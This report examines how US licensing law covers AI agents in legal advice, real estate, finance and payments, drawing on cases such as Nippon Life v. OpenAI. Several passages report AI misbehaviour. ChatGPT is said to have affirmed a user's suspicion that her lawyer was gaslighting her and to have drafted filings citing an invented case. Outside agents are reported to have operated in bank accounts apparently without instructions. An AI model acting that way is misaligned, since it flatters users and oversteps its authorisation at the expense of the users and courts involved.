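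Earlier disputes over books and software show how the limits on giving legal advice can change. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions by a non-lawyer, because it addressed the public rather than any one reader. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms from the user's answers. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban. That exemption may protect a chatbot with a prominent disclaimer in Texas, but the same product is at risk in states that have no such exemption.

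The most useful precedent against AI companies is probably a less well-known case, *In re Reynoso* (2007), in which the Ninth Circuit considered a website that prepared bankruptcy petitions. The site asked customers questions, chose which of their possessions the law would let them keep, and supplied the legal citations. The company argued that it was only selling software, but the court held that it had practised law because people had designed the program to give personalised advice, even if automatically. A court can therefore hold a software maker responsible without deciding that the software itself is a lawyer.

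### Who may file in court

Federal law lets people conduct their own cases "personally or by counsel". A company must use a lawyer in federal court, so the owner of a one-person firm can't have an AI agent draft the firm's reply to a lawsuit and then file it there. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every paper, or the litigant if they have no lawyer, and whoever signs is answerable for it. Lawyers file electronically, but people without a lawyer generally need the court's permission or a local rule that allows it. Reading court papers is much easier, because anyone can open an account and pay ten cents a page for most federal ones.

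The signature rule dates back to at least 1841, when the Illinois Supreme Court in *Robb v. Smith* rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed representative (Kalish, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, 2026). Judges in New York responded similarly in 2025 when a litigant tried to have an AI avatar argue his appeal. They stopped the video at once and rebuked him for not disclosing that the speaker was AI-generated (Pierga, *GPT, Esquire*, 2026).

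The licence requirement barely restricts AI when litigants sign their own filings. People without lawyers brought half of all new federal appeals in 2025, according to Pierga, and Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18 per cent of filings by such litigants. Courts penalise some of the errors afterwards. A Missouri appeals court ordered one litigant to pay $10,000 for a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases.

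People who use a chatbot in place of a lawyer may also lose confidentiality. Stanford Law School reports two rulings from 10 February 2026. In New York, a judge held that prosecutors could see a criminal defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, partly because it is not a licensed professional with duties to a client. In Michigan, a judge protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself in a civil case. She was in effect her own lawyer, whereas the New York defendant had a lawyer but hadn't used Claude at the lawyer's direction. A licensed lawyer therefore brings a legal protection that better software can't supply by itself.

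California's *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 30 September, prohibits attorneys from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. According to Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?*, the version the legislature passed also requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material, disclose AI use in court filings and keep confidential information out of public AI systems. Arbitrators may not delegate their decisions to AI either.

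The evidence for a protective motive is good here. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) refers to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges relied carelessly on faulty AI output. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk*. In *SB 574 Advances* (2026), the law firm Farella Braun + Martel expects the delegation ban to do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool. If so, the law mostly preserves the lawyer's final check and adds some paperwork. It does not address litigants without a lawyer.

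### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Dela Torre belongs to that last group. She had claimed long-term disability benefits from Nippon Life under her employer's insurance policy, sued when the insurer stopped paying, and settled in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her the settlement had ended it for good. According to the complaint, she then pasted his reply into ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and fired him after it answered that he was.

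On 22 January 2025 she filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case. Many more followed. On 13 February the judge refused to reopen it, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason". She then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit and filed dozens more papers there, including one that cited a decision that doesn't exist.

Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. It claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court process and practised law without a licence. The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order that would stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The order could matter far more than the money, since it might affect every Illinois tenant who asks ChatGPT about a lease.

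OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May. It argued that ChatGPT is "not a person" and uses no legal skill, that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with a tool, and that dealing with bad arguments was the job of the judge in her cases, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. Kalish accuses the company of contradicting itself, because it praises ChatGPT as a help to litigants while describing it as a predictor of words. The two positions are compatible, since a book of legal forms also helps litigants without having any intentions.

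Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI is responsible for how it trained its product. It also cited OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which describes AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. That report concerns agents being tested in 2026, so it is weak evidence of a chatbot's intent in January 2025.

The complaint also has a problem with inducement. By the insurer's own account, Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January that she wanted to challenge the settlement, four days before she turned to ChatGPT. The wish to challenge it therefore didn't come from ChatGPT, though ChatGPT may have strengthened her resolve and certainly made the filings cheaper. The unlicensed-practice claim seems stronger on whether OpenAI can be liable at all, because Illinois law lets the word "person" in a statute extend to corporations, and the court in *Reynoso*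 held a company responsible for what its software did. However, the software in that case was a bankruptcy site with a single legal purpose, whereas ChatGPT has thousands of purposes.

Kalish notes that Nippon Life did not plead a 1917 Illinois statute against corporations providing legal services, although it was an obvious fit. The insurer is also an unusual plaintiff, because *Robb v. Smith* described the licensing rule as protecting clients from the ignorance of "pretenders", and Nippon Life was the supposed client's opponent. In early October 2026, the case was still pending, and the judge had both sides' arguments on dismissal.

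Two gatekeepers did their jobs when the lawyer refused to pursue a hopeless motion and the judge rejected it within about three weeks. But Dela Torre could go around the lawyer, and the judge could act only after Nippon Life had begun paying to respond. When a motion cost thousands of dollars to prepare, the expense kept people from filing many bad ones. ChatGPT removed most of that cost for the person filing, but the opponent still had to pay as much to respond.

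Kahana would treat the dispute as a defective-product case. A court would ask whether OpenAI could reasonably have built in safeguards, such as hard-coded refusals to give tailored legal conclusions, and wouldn't have to decide whether AI can practise law. His theory is neater than the insurer's, but his remedy would deprive honest users of a lot of useful help. The debtor with the seven-year-old debt needs the kind of tailored conclusion that Kahana wants the software to refuse. Product liability doesn't depend on a licensing statute, so it could also cover medical advice. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

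### DoNotPay and false claims about lawyers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found it easier to act against DoNotPay, which overstated what its software could do. The company advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and sold subscriptions for drafting legal documents. The FTC alleged in 2024 that DoNotPay had never tested whether the output matched a human lawyer's work and had not employed lawyers to check it. Under an order that the FTC finalised in early 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000, had to notify past subscribers and may not advertise its service as equal to a professional's without evidence.

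The order is based on deception, not licensing, so DoNotPay could keep selling the same documents if it described them honestly. A small Illinois law firm, MillerKing, had sued DoNotPay for practising law without a licence, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm could not show that it had lost clients or suffered other concrete harm. Nippon Life can cite a $300,000 bill as concrete harm.

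A New York bill would combine the two approaches. It would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, which described the bill as advancing in March 2026. The right to sue matters because an injured user would not have to wait for a prosecutor or a licensing board to act.

### How free speech limits licensing

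Lawyers and therapists do most of their work by talking or writing, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects both. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate, less protected category, but confirmed that states may regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally restricts speech. Whether a law survives therefore depends largely on whether the court sees it as regulating speech or conduct. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state must usually show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test. A law that restricts speech only incidentally has to pass an easier test, called intermediate scrutiny.

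Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers to give free advice to people in New York whom debt collectors had sued. The volunteers would tell each person which boxes to tick on a one-page form, and this would be practising law without a licence. In 2022 a federal judge blocked New York from prosecuting them. The Second Circuit overturned that ruling in September 2025, in *Upsolve v. James*. The court held that the licensing rule does not depend on the content of the speech, and sent the case back for the judge to apply intermediate scrutiny.

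Michael Jones, a drone photographer in North Carolina, lost a similar argument about maps. He sold aerial images to landowners and wanted to add measurements and property lines, but the state's surveying board warned him that he needed a licence. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit ruled for the board in *360 Virtual Drone Services v. Ritter*, even though Jones used software to produce his maps, as an AI developer would. The court treated the licensing requirement as a regulation of professional conduct and accepted that mistaken measurements could harm people who rely on them.

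The Supreme Court was less deferential in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), about Colorado's ban on therapy that aims to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. It held that the ban, as applied to a counsellor who only talks to clients, regulates speech based on viewpoint and needs stricter review than the lower courts had given it. Most licensing laws should remain valid after this ruling, because a licence requirement doesn't normally favour one opinion over another. A law that let therapy chatbots express some views about a client's identity but not others would be harder to defend.

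AI companies also have to show that somebody's speech is at stake. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Users may have a better argument, since the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. But if a state may stop a trained volunteer from explaining a one-page form for free, it can probably stop a company from selling the same explanation. Rules against false claims, like the FTC's order, are even safer from a First Amendment challenge, because misleading advertising gets almost no protection.

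### What the statutes leave open

Regulators have begun to take a position before the courts do. Rohit Chopra, a former head of the CFPB, now leads California's new Business & Consumer Services Agency, which combines dozens of licensing boards and departments. In *Ensuring New Technologies Benefit All Californians*, a post of 31 August 2026, Chopra wrote that the agency would examine whether some uses of new technology break the bans on unlicensed practice of medicine and other professions. At an event in New York in November, he said "There is no AI exception", according to a Reuters account that EconoTimes relayed in *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026). The agency was considering going to court, but Reuters named no company or specific violation.

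Chopra's principle is sound but limited. A clinic that needs a licence to diagnose patients still needs one when it uses a chatbot. But the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can accept this and still deny that it diagnoses anyone, arguing that its users do the diagnosing. Terms of service support this argument. According to Nippon Life, OpenAI's terms have prohibited using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice since October 2025. Nippon Life treats the change as a sign that OpenAI knew people were using it that way. None of the older statutes settles whether such a ban matters if the company doesn't enforce it in the software.

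The newer texts leave a different gap, which is how much a human has to do. Suppose a doctor approves 300 AI-written treatment plans a day and spends 20 seconds on each, or 100 minutes in all. AB 1979 would forbid AI to "independently perform" the work, and SB 574 forbids lawyers to delegate theirs to AI, but neither sets a minimum amount of reading. A court might find that 20 seconds is enough for a repeat prescription but far too little for a cancer treatment. Until courts or licensing boards decide, a company can reduce the human's part to almost nothing and still claim that a licensed professional made the decision.

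## Legal texts and access rules: who may sell homes, handle money and read the records

In real estate and finance, how much an AI agent can do depends heavily on whether the law licenses a firm or a person. A licensed firm can give much of its work to software, as automated investment advisers have done in the United States since about 2010. A mortgage originator's licence belongs to an individual, so a human has to stay in the job. Many other barriers come from contracts, mainly the terms on which brokers and banks let outsiders use their systems.

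### Selling other people's homes

In California, anyone paid to negotiate the price of someone else's house, offer it for sale, look for buyers, find tenants or collect the rent needs a real estate licence. An unlicensed person who does this work risks a fine of up to $20,000 and six months in jail, and a company risks a fine of up to $60,000. Unlicensed brokers also can't sue for their commission, so their customers can refuse to pay.

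Courts have limited the licence requirement. In *Tyrone v. Kelley* (1973), California's Supreme Court accepted that someone may introduce a buyer to a seller for a fee without a licence if they take no part in the negotiation. In 2004 a federal judge ruled that the state could not demand a licence from ForSaleByOwner.com, a website that published owners' advertisements, while letting newspapers do much the same without one. An AI company that matches buyers with sellers and leaves them to negotiate is therefore legally safer than one whose agent negotiates for them.

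Owners need no licence to sell their own homes, and Florida's exemption for owners covered Robert Levine's sale, in which he used ChatGPT. The owner is still responsible for what the software writes. California sellers must usually disclose the defects they know about. An AI agent can fill in the disclosure form, but it will leave out a leaking roof unless the owner mentions it.

A company that wants to sell other people's homes with software could become a broker itself. California licenses corporations if a licensed human broker serves as an officer and supervises the work. If that officer earns $200,000 a year and the company sells 2,000 houses a year, the officer costs $100 a sale and has about an hour for each. This is legally risky because a broker may not pay an unlicensed person to do licensed work, and the statute doesn't mention software. The company's licence might cover the software's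 acts if a court treated them as the company's own, as the Ninth Circuit did with the bankruptcy website in *Reynoso*.

Ghoddusi and Hajrasouliha (2024) surveyed 188 licence holders for California's regulator in *Agent-Next*. Only about 3 per cent thought digital systems would replace human agents entirely, while 32 per cent thought the industry would need fewer agents. The researchers had invited more than 5,000 people, so those who replied may not be typical, and AI has improved a great deal since. The study lists a smaller population of licensees as a risk of new technology, but while that would be bad for licensees, it might not be bad for house buyers.

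### Who gets into the MLS

Contracts, not statutes, close the multiple listing service (MLS) to the public. Associations of estate agents own most MLSs. The model rules of the National Association of Realtors, their national body, admit brokers who hold a state licence and cooperate with other members in selling homes. Salespeople who work for a member also get access. WAV Group, a consultancy that advises MLSs, describes a state licence as the one shared condition of access, though members also pay fees and accept the rules. Because the owners tie membership to a licence, the legal limit on who may sell homes also limits who may read the listings.

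An owner can't normally enter a house in the multiple listing service (MLS), but some licensed brokers will do it for a flat fee of a few hundred dollars and leave the rest of the sale to the owner. An AI agent could find such a broker and prepare the entry.

Buyers may lose more, because the MLS also records what houses sold for. In most states anyone can look up sale prices in public records, but Texas and about a dozen other states don't require the parties to disclose them. In Texas, an AI agent without MLS access has to estimate a house's value largely from asking prices and tax valuations, while a broker's agent with access could look up what the house next door sold for last month.

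MLS members can pass much of the data on. Under Internet Data Exchange (IDX), brokers let one another display their listings on public websites. A virtual office website (VOW) gives a broker's registered customers more detail. Technology companies can build both kinds of site for a broker if they sign the MLS's data licence. They can also become brokers, as the listing site Zillow did, and in 2021 Zillow began to receive IDX feeds as a member. An AI developer could do the same but would have to accept the restrictions that come with the data.

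The terms of a multiple listing service (MLS) bind only those who agree to them. Copyright law protects listing photographs and descriptions from copying by anyone, but the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that it does not protect facts. A company that never accepted an MLS's terms may therefore be freer to copy a house's price from a public page than a broker who pays for membership, unless the website's own terms forbid it.

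### Feeding listings to AI systems

Trade bodies wrote the IDX and VOW rules for websites that people read. Real Estate News' *AI and real estate data* (2026) reports that brokers now want to put MLS data into language models and combine it with their customer files, and that the old rules are unclear on whether they may. In response, Doorify, an MLS in North Carolina, has written a data agreement that defines prohibited uses, especially those involving consumers' private data. This replaces the older approach of giving brokers a narrow list of approved uses, so a broker there can try a new AI tool without waiting for someone to add it to a list.

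Doorify has a good reason to restrict part of its database. Its chief executive, Matt Fowler, says MLS records may include buyers' details, showing schedules and sometimes financial data. A burglar could use a showing schedule. But privacy doesn't explain restrictions on the asking price or the number of bedrooms, which sellers want as many people as possible to see.

In October 2025 Zillow launched an app inside ChatGPT that shows matching homes and a map when a user describes what they want. Users continue on Zillow's site to arrange a viewing. The National Association of Realtors' policy requires members to keep control of any display of other brokers' listings and to be able to correct it. Zillow can argue that it controls the panel it supplies, even though OpenAI runs the page around it. That argument is weaker if ChatGPT then describes the homes in its own words, because Zillow can't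 correct those descriptions.

WAV Group wants MLSs to run their own connections for AI systems, using a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. In October 2025 it knew of no MLS that had finished one, though two were close. It feared that brokers would otherwise send listings straight to ChatGPT or Claude, after which "the MLS is no longer essential". WAV Group sells advice to MLSs, so it has a stake in their survival. It also argues that the present system protects consumers, and buyers do benefit from seeing nearly every house in one place. If each broker gave its listings to a different AI company, a buyer might miss the best house. But a chatbot that received every broker's listings would hurt only the MLS and would serve buyers equally well.

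California has legislated on what buyers see in listings but left contracts to determine who may use the data. Since January 2026, state law has required brokers and salespeople to disclose digitally altered listing photos and give buyers access to the originals. MLS rules already covered some of this. Doorify, an MLS, found violations when one agent digitally removed an unsightly gas meter and another listing showed three outside steps instead of the actual four, because both edits changed a material fact. But an MLS can discipline only its members, and California's law applies only to licensees and people acting for them. Neither rule covers an owner who uses AI to erase a gas meter before selling the house privately, though ordinary fraud law still applies.

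### Investment advice: a licence for a firm

Federal law has been less strict about software that gives investment advice. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers any "person" who advises others about securities for pay, including companies. Firms managing over about $100 million generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and smaller ones with the states. A firm that advises clients only through an interactive website can register with the SEC whatever its size. It must describe its business, fees and conflicts of interest, appoint a compliance officer and act in its clients' best interests. It doesn't have to pass an exam or have a human approve each recommendation.

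Robo-advisers, or automated investment advisers, developed under these rules. The client answers questions about age, income and tolerance for losses, and the software chooses a mix of funds, buys them and keeps the mix steady. For example, it might put $6,000 of a client's $10,000 into shares and the rest into bonds. If the shares rise by 30 per cent, they are worth $7,800 out of $11,800, or 66 per cent. The software then sells $720 of shares and buys bonds to return to 60 per cent. Robo-advisers commonly charge about 0.25 per cent a year and human advisers about 1 per cent, so a client with $100,000 would pay roughly $250 a year instead of $1,000.

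Most states also license the individuals who advise clients on a firm's behalf. This requirement affects robo-advisers little, because few of their clients ever speak to an employee. A broker's business depends more on individual licences, but it too can put software between its licensed staff and its customers.

The SEC has punished robo-advisers under the same rules as human advisers. In 2018 Wealthfront paid $250,000 after falsely telling clients that it monitored their accounts for a kind of trade that could cancel a tax benefit. Such trades occurred in at least 31 per cent of the accounts using its tax strategy. In 2022 Charles Schwab's companies paid $187 million over a robo-adviser that held much of clients' money in cash, from which Schwab profited, without properly disclosing the cost. These cases show that a regulator can hold a firm responsible for what its software does. But the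 SEC acted after clients had lost money, so the cases don't show that oversight can stop the harm before it happens.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not need to register, because he gave the same advice to every reader. A chatbot that tells a 60-year-old with $40,000 in savings which funds to sell gives much more personal advice. Its developer can argue that users pay for a general assistant, not investment advice. No court seems to have settled the question.

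### Brokers who trade for others

US law treats advising a client to buy shares and buying them for the client as separate businesses. A firm that carries out trades for others must register with the SEC as a broker-dealer and join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. Employees who deal with customers or trades must pass exams, and the firm must assign each of them a qualified supervisor. FINRA told firms in 2024 that these duties also apply when they use generative AI. Customers who trade for themselves need no licence, and some brokers let customers' own software place orders.

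Since 2017, FINRA has required anyone at a member firm who is mainly responsible for designing a share-trading algorithm to register as a securities trader and pass an exam. The algorithm then trades without anyone approving each order. A similar rule for real estate might license the engineers who design a negotiating agent, though a trader's exam is a poor test of whether someone can write safe software.

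The SEC also requires automatic checks. Its 2010 market access rule makes broker-dealers limit the orders they send to an exchange, so that a computer rejects any that are obviously too large or would exceed a customer's credit. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls. A human reading each order would have been far too slow to help, which is a good argument for automating some oversight points. Such checks cost almost nothing per order.

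### Mortgages: a licence for a person

In 2008, after the housing crash, Congress required individual licences for mortgage loan originators who work outside banks. Applicants must take at least 20 hours of classes, pass a national exam, and submit fingerprints and a credit report, none of which software can do. Under federal guidance, a person takes an application even if they only type the borrower's details into an online system for the borrower.

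Bank employees who do the same work must register and give fingerprints, but the 2008 law exempts them from the classes and the exam. Congress presumably trusted banks and their examiners to supervise these employees. The exemption weakens the argument that borrowers need an originator who has passed the exam. AI could be handled in a similar way, with a supervised lender answering for the software as it does for an untested employee.

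Software can still do most of the originator's work. A lender's website, for example, can collect the application without staff involvement. But federal rules require the main loan documents to carry the name and registration number of the individual originator with primary responsibility for the loan. The rules don't limit how many loans can carry one person's name. If software lets an originator handle 1,000 loans a year instead of 100, the licence has slowed the software much less than a rule requiring a set number of hours per loan would.

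### What banks must know about their customers

Federal rules require a bank to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, such as a Social Security number, before opening an account. The bank must then verify the customer's identity from documents or by comparing the details with other records. If the customer is a company, the bank must generally identify one person who controls it and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it. An AI agent is neither a person nor a company, so it can only fill in the forms for someone else.

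In November 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network invited comments on changes to banks' customer checks. According to PYMNTS's *Bessent Says Proposed FinCEN Rule Cuts Bank Red Tape to Fight Crime* (2026), the Treasury secretary presented the proposal as a way to reduce paperwork. With less paperwork, an AI agent would also save customers less work.

The identity check attaches a name to the account but does not establish who gives the orders later. If a customer opens an account on Monday and an agent sends 500 payments from it on Tuesday, the bank need not identify the customer again for each payment, though it has a separate duty to watch for suspicious activity. For AI agents, the identity rule is useful mainly because it gives investigators a person to find, which meets one of the objections to holding an agent liable.

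An agent can avoid the identity check by using cryptocurrency. Software can hold the secret key that controls a digital wallet, and nobody has to prove their identity to create a wallet. US exchanges that change cryptocurrency into dollars must identify their customers, but the wallet's owner can avoid that check too by paying a seller who accepts cryptocurrency directly.

### The right to bank data

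An agent that only reads an account should face fewer legal obstacles than one that moves money. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. The Act's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress wasn't thinking of AI agents, but a company that runs one on a customer's behalf could argue that it qualifies.

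In 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that spelled out customers' right to their data from current accounts and credit cards. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) explains that most larger institutions would have to supply 24 months of transactions free to the customer or to a third party the customer had authorised. The third party could collect only what it reasonably needed for the service, and would need fresh permission after a year. The rule also covered the details needed to start a payment from the account, but it gave nobody a right to log in and make a payment.

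Banks sued the CFPB on the day it finished its open banking rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky has since barred the bureau from enforcing the rule, after finding that it probably exceeded the bureau's powers. Ballard Spahr's *Judge delays effective dates of CFPB’s open banking rule* reports that the first banks would otherwise have had to comply by 30 June 2026. The rule remains on the books and the order binds only the CFPB, so state attorneys general could try to enforce it.

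The CFPB now wants to rewrite the rule. In August 2026 it sent a new proposal for White House review. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) notes that the text was still secret. The bureau does not appear to have published the proposal by early December. It had earlier asked for comments on whether banks may charge for access and on who counts as a customer's representative. The second question could matter more to AI developers. If only guardians, trustees and people with similar duties qualify, a company that runs a personal agent would have no right to the data and would need a deal with each bank.

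### Who pays for access

Banks argue that they shouldn't have to give other companies data for free, since secure connections cost money to build and run. In 2025, JPMorgan Chase told data companies that it would start charging them. That September it agreed on prices with Plaid, a firm that connects apps to bank accounts, but the two did not publish the terms. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the CFPB is considering a compromise that would let banks charge after a certain number of free requests. Experts in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) say the losing side is likely to sue.

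A fee per request would cost AI agents more than older apps. A budgeting app that checks an account once a day makes about 30 requests a month, while an agent that checks every hour makes 720. Suppose a bank allowed 100 free requests per account each month and charged one cent for each additional request. The budgeting app would pay nothing, and the agent would pay $6.20 a month per account. That price is fair if each request costs the bank a cent, and it gives the developer a reason to check less often.

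JPMorgan reportedly planned to charge the highest fees to companies that handle payments, which suggests a second motive. According to the Congressional Research Service, banks earn fees when customers pay by card and earn much less when money moves directly between accounts. A high price for the data that makes direct payments possible would protect the card fees. The bank could respond that direct payments carry more fraud risk and offer customers weaker protection. Published costs would help settle which explanation is right, but the secrecy of the Plaid deal makes that harder.

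The dispute has not stopped data sharing. At least 100 million consumers had given third parties access to their data by 2024, and American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* describes many banks signing agreements without waiting for the rule. A bill in New York would ban fees, extend coverage to small-business accounts and set penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. For now, an AI agent's access to bank records depends mainly on private contracts.

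### Agents inside bank accounts

Without such a contract, an agent can log in with its user's password, though most banks' terms forbid this. In October 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that large US banks had found outside agents operating in customer accounts, some apparently acting without instructions, and that agents had also phoned banks' call centres (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Morgan Stanley has blocked outside agents but says it has seen no rogue ones on its platforms.

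JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict agents too. Most banks are moving towards read-only access, which would let an agent check a buyer's savings but not send the deposit on a house. JPMorgan says it is working on a safer way to give agents access.

Customers have a lot to lose if an agent makes a mistake. Federal rules limit what they owe for an unauthorised electronic transfer, often to $50 if they report it quickly. But the limit doesn't apply if the customer gave the password to the person who made the transfer, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's orders. JPMorgan's executives have warned that customers could be liable for what an agent does with their login. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation over how consumer protection law applies.

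The Ninth Circuit viewed Perplexity's shopping assistant as its user's tool. The same reasoning could leave users without a refund from their bank when an assistant sends a payment by mistake, because the payment would count as the user's own.

If banks can refuse refunds, they have less financial reason to block agents, though they still have to deal with angry customers and may lose in court. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gave another reason for blocking them. He said the firm wants "control over authentication and the experience", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Controlling authentication protects customers from theft, but controlling the experience mostly protects Schwab from an agent that might move their savings to a cheaper broker. Wurster also said the firm had not had to block many agents,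 so users probably lose little at present.

The GUARD Financial Data Act, proposed in Congress, would require banks to let data companies log in with a customer's password unless the customer opts out. AI developers could then read accounts without making a deal with each bank. The bill would also preserve a method that banks have good security reasons to abandon, since a company that holds a million passwords is an attractive target for hackers.

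### How agents pay for things

Card networks have been more welcoming to AI agents than banks have. Visa agreed in June 2026 to build payments into OpenAI's products (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI agents will soon be able to make Visa payments for you*). In November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, buy things. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the company built the wallet with Visa, Mastercard and American Express and would offer it first to US Pro subscribers.

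The agent chooses the goods and fills in the order. The user sees the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. The shop receives a token instead of the card number, and the card network can match the token to the real card. The agent never sees the card details, so a website that tricks it into revealing information can't get the card details. Users keep their usual card protections for eligible disputes.

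No US statute requires that fingerprint. EU law generally requires two separate proofs of identity for an online payment, with exceptions such as small sums. OpenAI could therefore relax its check more easily in the United States. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the company expects users to delegate more over time. While the check lasts, it lets the buyer stop a wrong order before paying. It works less well against a fraudulent shop that looks genuine to both the agent and its user.

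OpenAI would face a much heavier burden if it held customers' money, because nearly every state requires a licence for companies that receive money from one person and send it to another. The wallet passes on a token while the banks move the money, so OpenAI probably doesn't need those licences.

Shops can still refuse agents, and some ban them in their terms. Automatic fraud filters may also block an agent's purchase even where the shop would welcome it (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). OpenAI has published guidance to help shops recognise its agents. A shop has a strong incentive to fix its filters because it loses a sale with every wrong refusal, while a bank loses much less by blocking an agent.

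### Who must act, and what an agent may do

The table gives the position in the United States in late 2026. Real estate law varies by state, and the entries follow California's.

| Act | Who must perform or permit it | Source of the rule | How far an AI agent may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling your own home | The owner | Law (no broker's licence needed) | Nearly everything except signing the deed |
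| Negotiating a sale for someone else, for pay | A licensed broker, or a salesperson working for one | Law | Research and drafting; negotiation under a broker's licence is untested |
| Reading the full MLS | A member broker | MLS contract | Whatever the MLS lets the broker's software do |
| Showing other brokers' listings in a chatbot | A member broker that controls the display | MLS contract; copyright law for photos and text | Search and display through an approved app |
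| Giving personal investment advice as a business | A registered firm | Law | The whole service, with the firm liable |
| Trading securities for others | A registered broker-dealer | Law and FINRA rules | Placing orders within automatic limits |
| Originating a mortgage | A licensed individual or registered bank employee | Law | Most of the preparation, with a named human responsible |
| Opening a bank account | An identified person or company | Law | Filling in the forms |
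| Reading bank data | The customer and the bank | Mostly contract while the CFPB can't enforce its section 1033 rule | Reading through an approved connection |
| Sending money from a bank account | The customer and the bank | Mostly the bank's terms | Preparing the payment; many large banks restrict outside agents |
| Buying goods with ChatGPT Wallet | The cardholder and the shop | Contract | Everything up to the user's approval |

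## Price and quality studies: what licensing has done to customers

Licensing a trade in the United States raises its wages by roughly 15 per cent, and customers usually pay more. The effect on quality is harder to establish. In most of the trades economists have studied, stricter rules brought no measurable improvement, but early licensing laws for midwives appear to have saved many mothers' lives. All of this evidence concerns human workers.

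### How to isolate the effect of a licence

One way to measure the effect of licensing is to compare licensed and unlicensed workers in the same trade. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) found that licensed workers earn about 16 per cent more an hour than similar people without a licence. Licensing may not cause all of this gap, because people who get a licence may also be more able or more ambitious and might have earned more anyway.

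Economists therefore prefer to compare places with different rules. Suppose opticians earn $23 an hour in a state that licenses them and $20 in a state that doesn't. If other trades pay 10 per cent more in the first state, its opticians would probably have earned about $22 without the licence, so the licence raised their pay by about $1. The method fails if something else affects those opticians' pay in particular, such as a powerful association that won them the licence and also raised their pay in other ways.

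When a state passes a new licensing law, researchers can compare results before and after it, using states that didn't change their rules to estimate what would have happened without the law. Permanent differences between states cancel out, but the estimate can still be wrong if something else changed in the same year. Records from an online platform or a hospital show individual jobs and patients, which makes it easier to compare similar cases.

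None of these methods works well for a licence that every state requires, because there is no state without the requirement to compare against. Every state licenses doctors, lawyers and real estate brokers, so the evidence is weakest for the licences that matter most to AI agents.

### Opticians, electricians and dental assistants

Kleiner and Soltas studied occupations that only some states license. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin does not, and 21 states license the opticians who dispense glasses. They measured how far the law requires a licence by the share of workers in each occupation and state who hold one. Going from no licensed workers to all of them raised wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but cut employment by 29 per cent and delayed workers' entry into the occupation by about 1.1 years.

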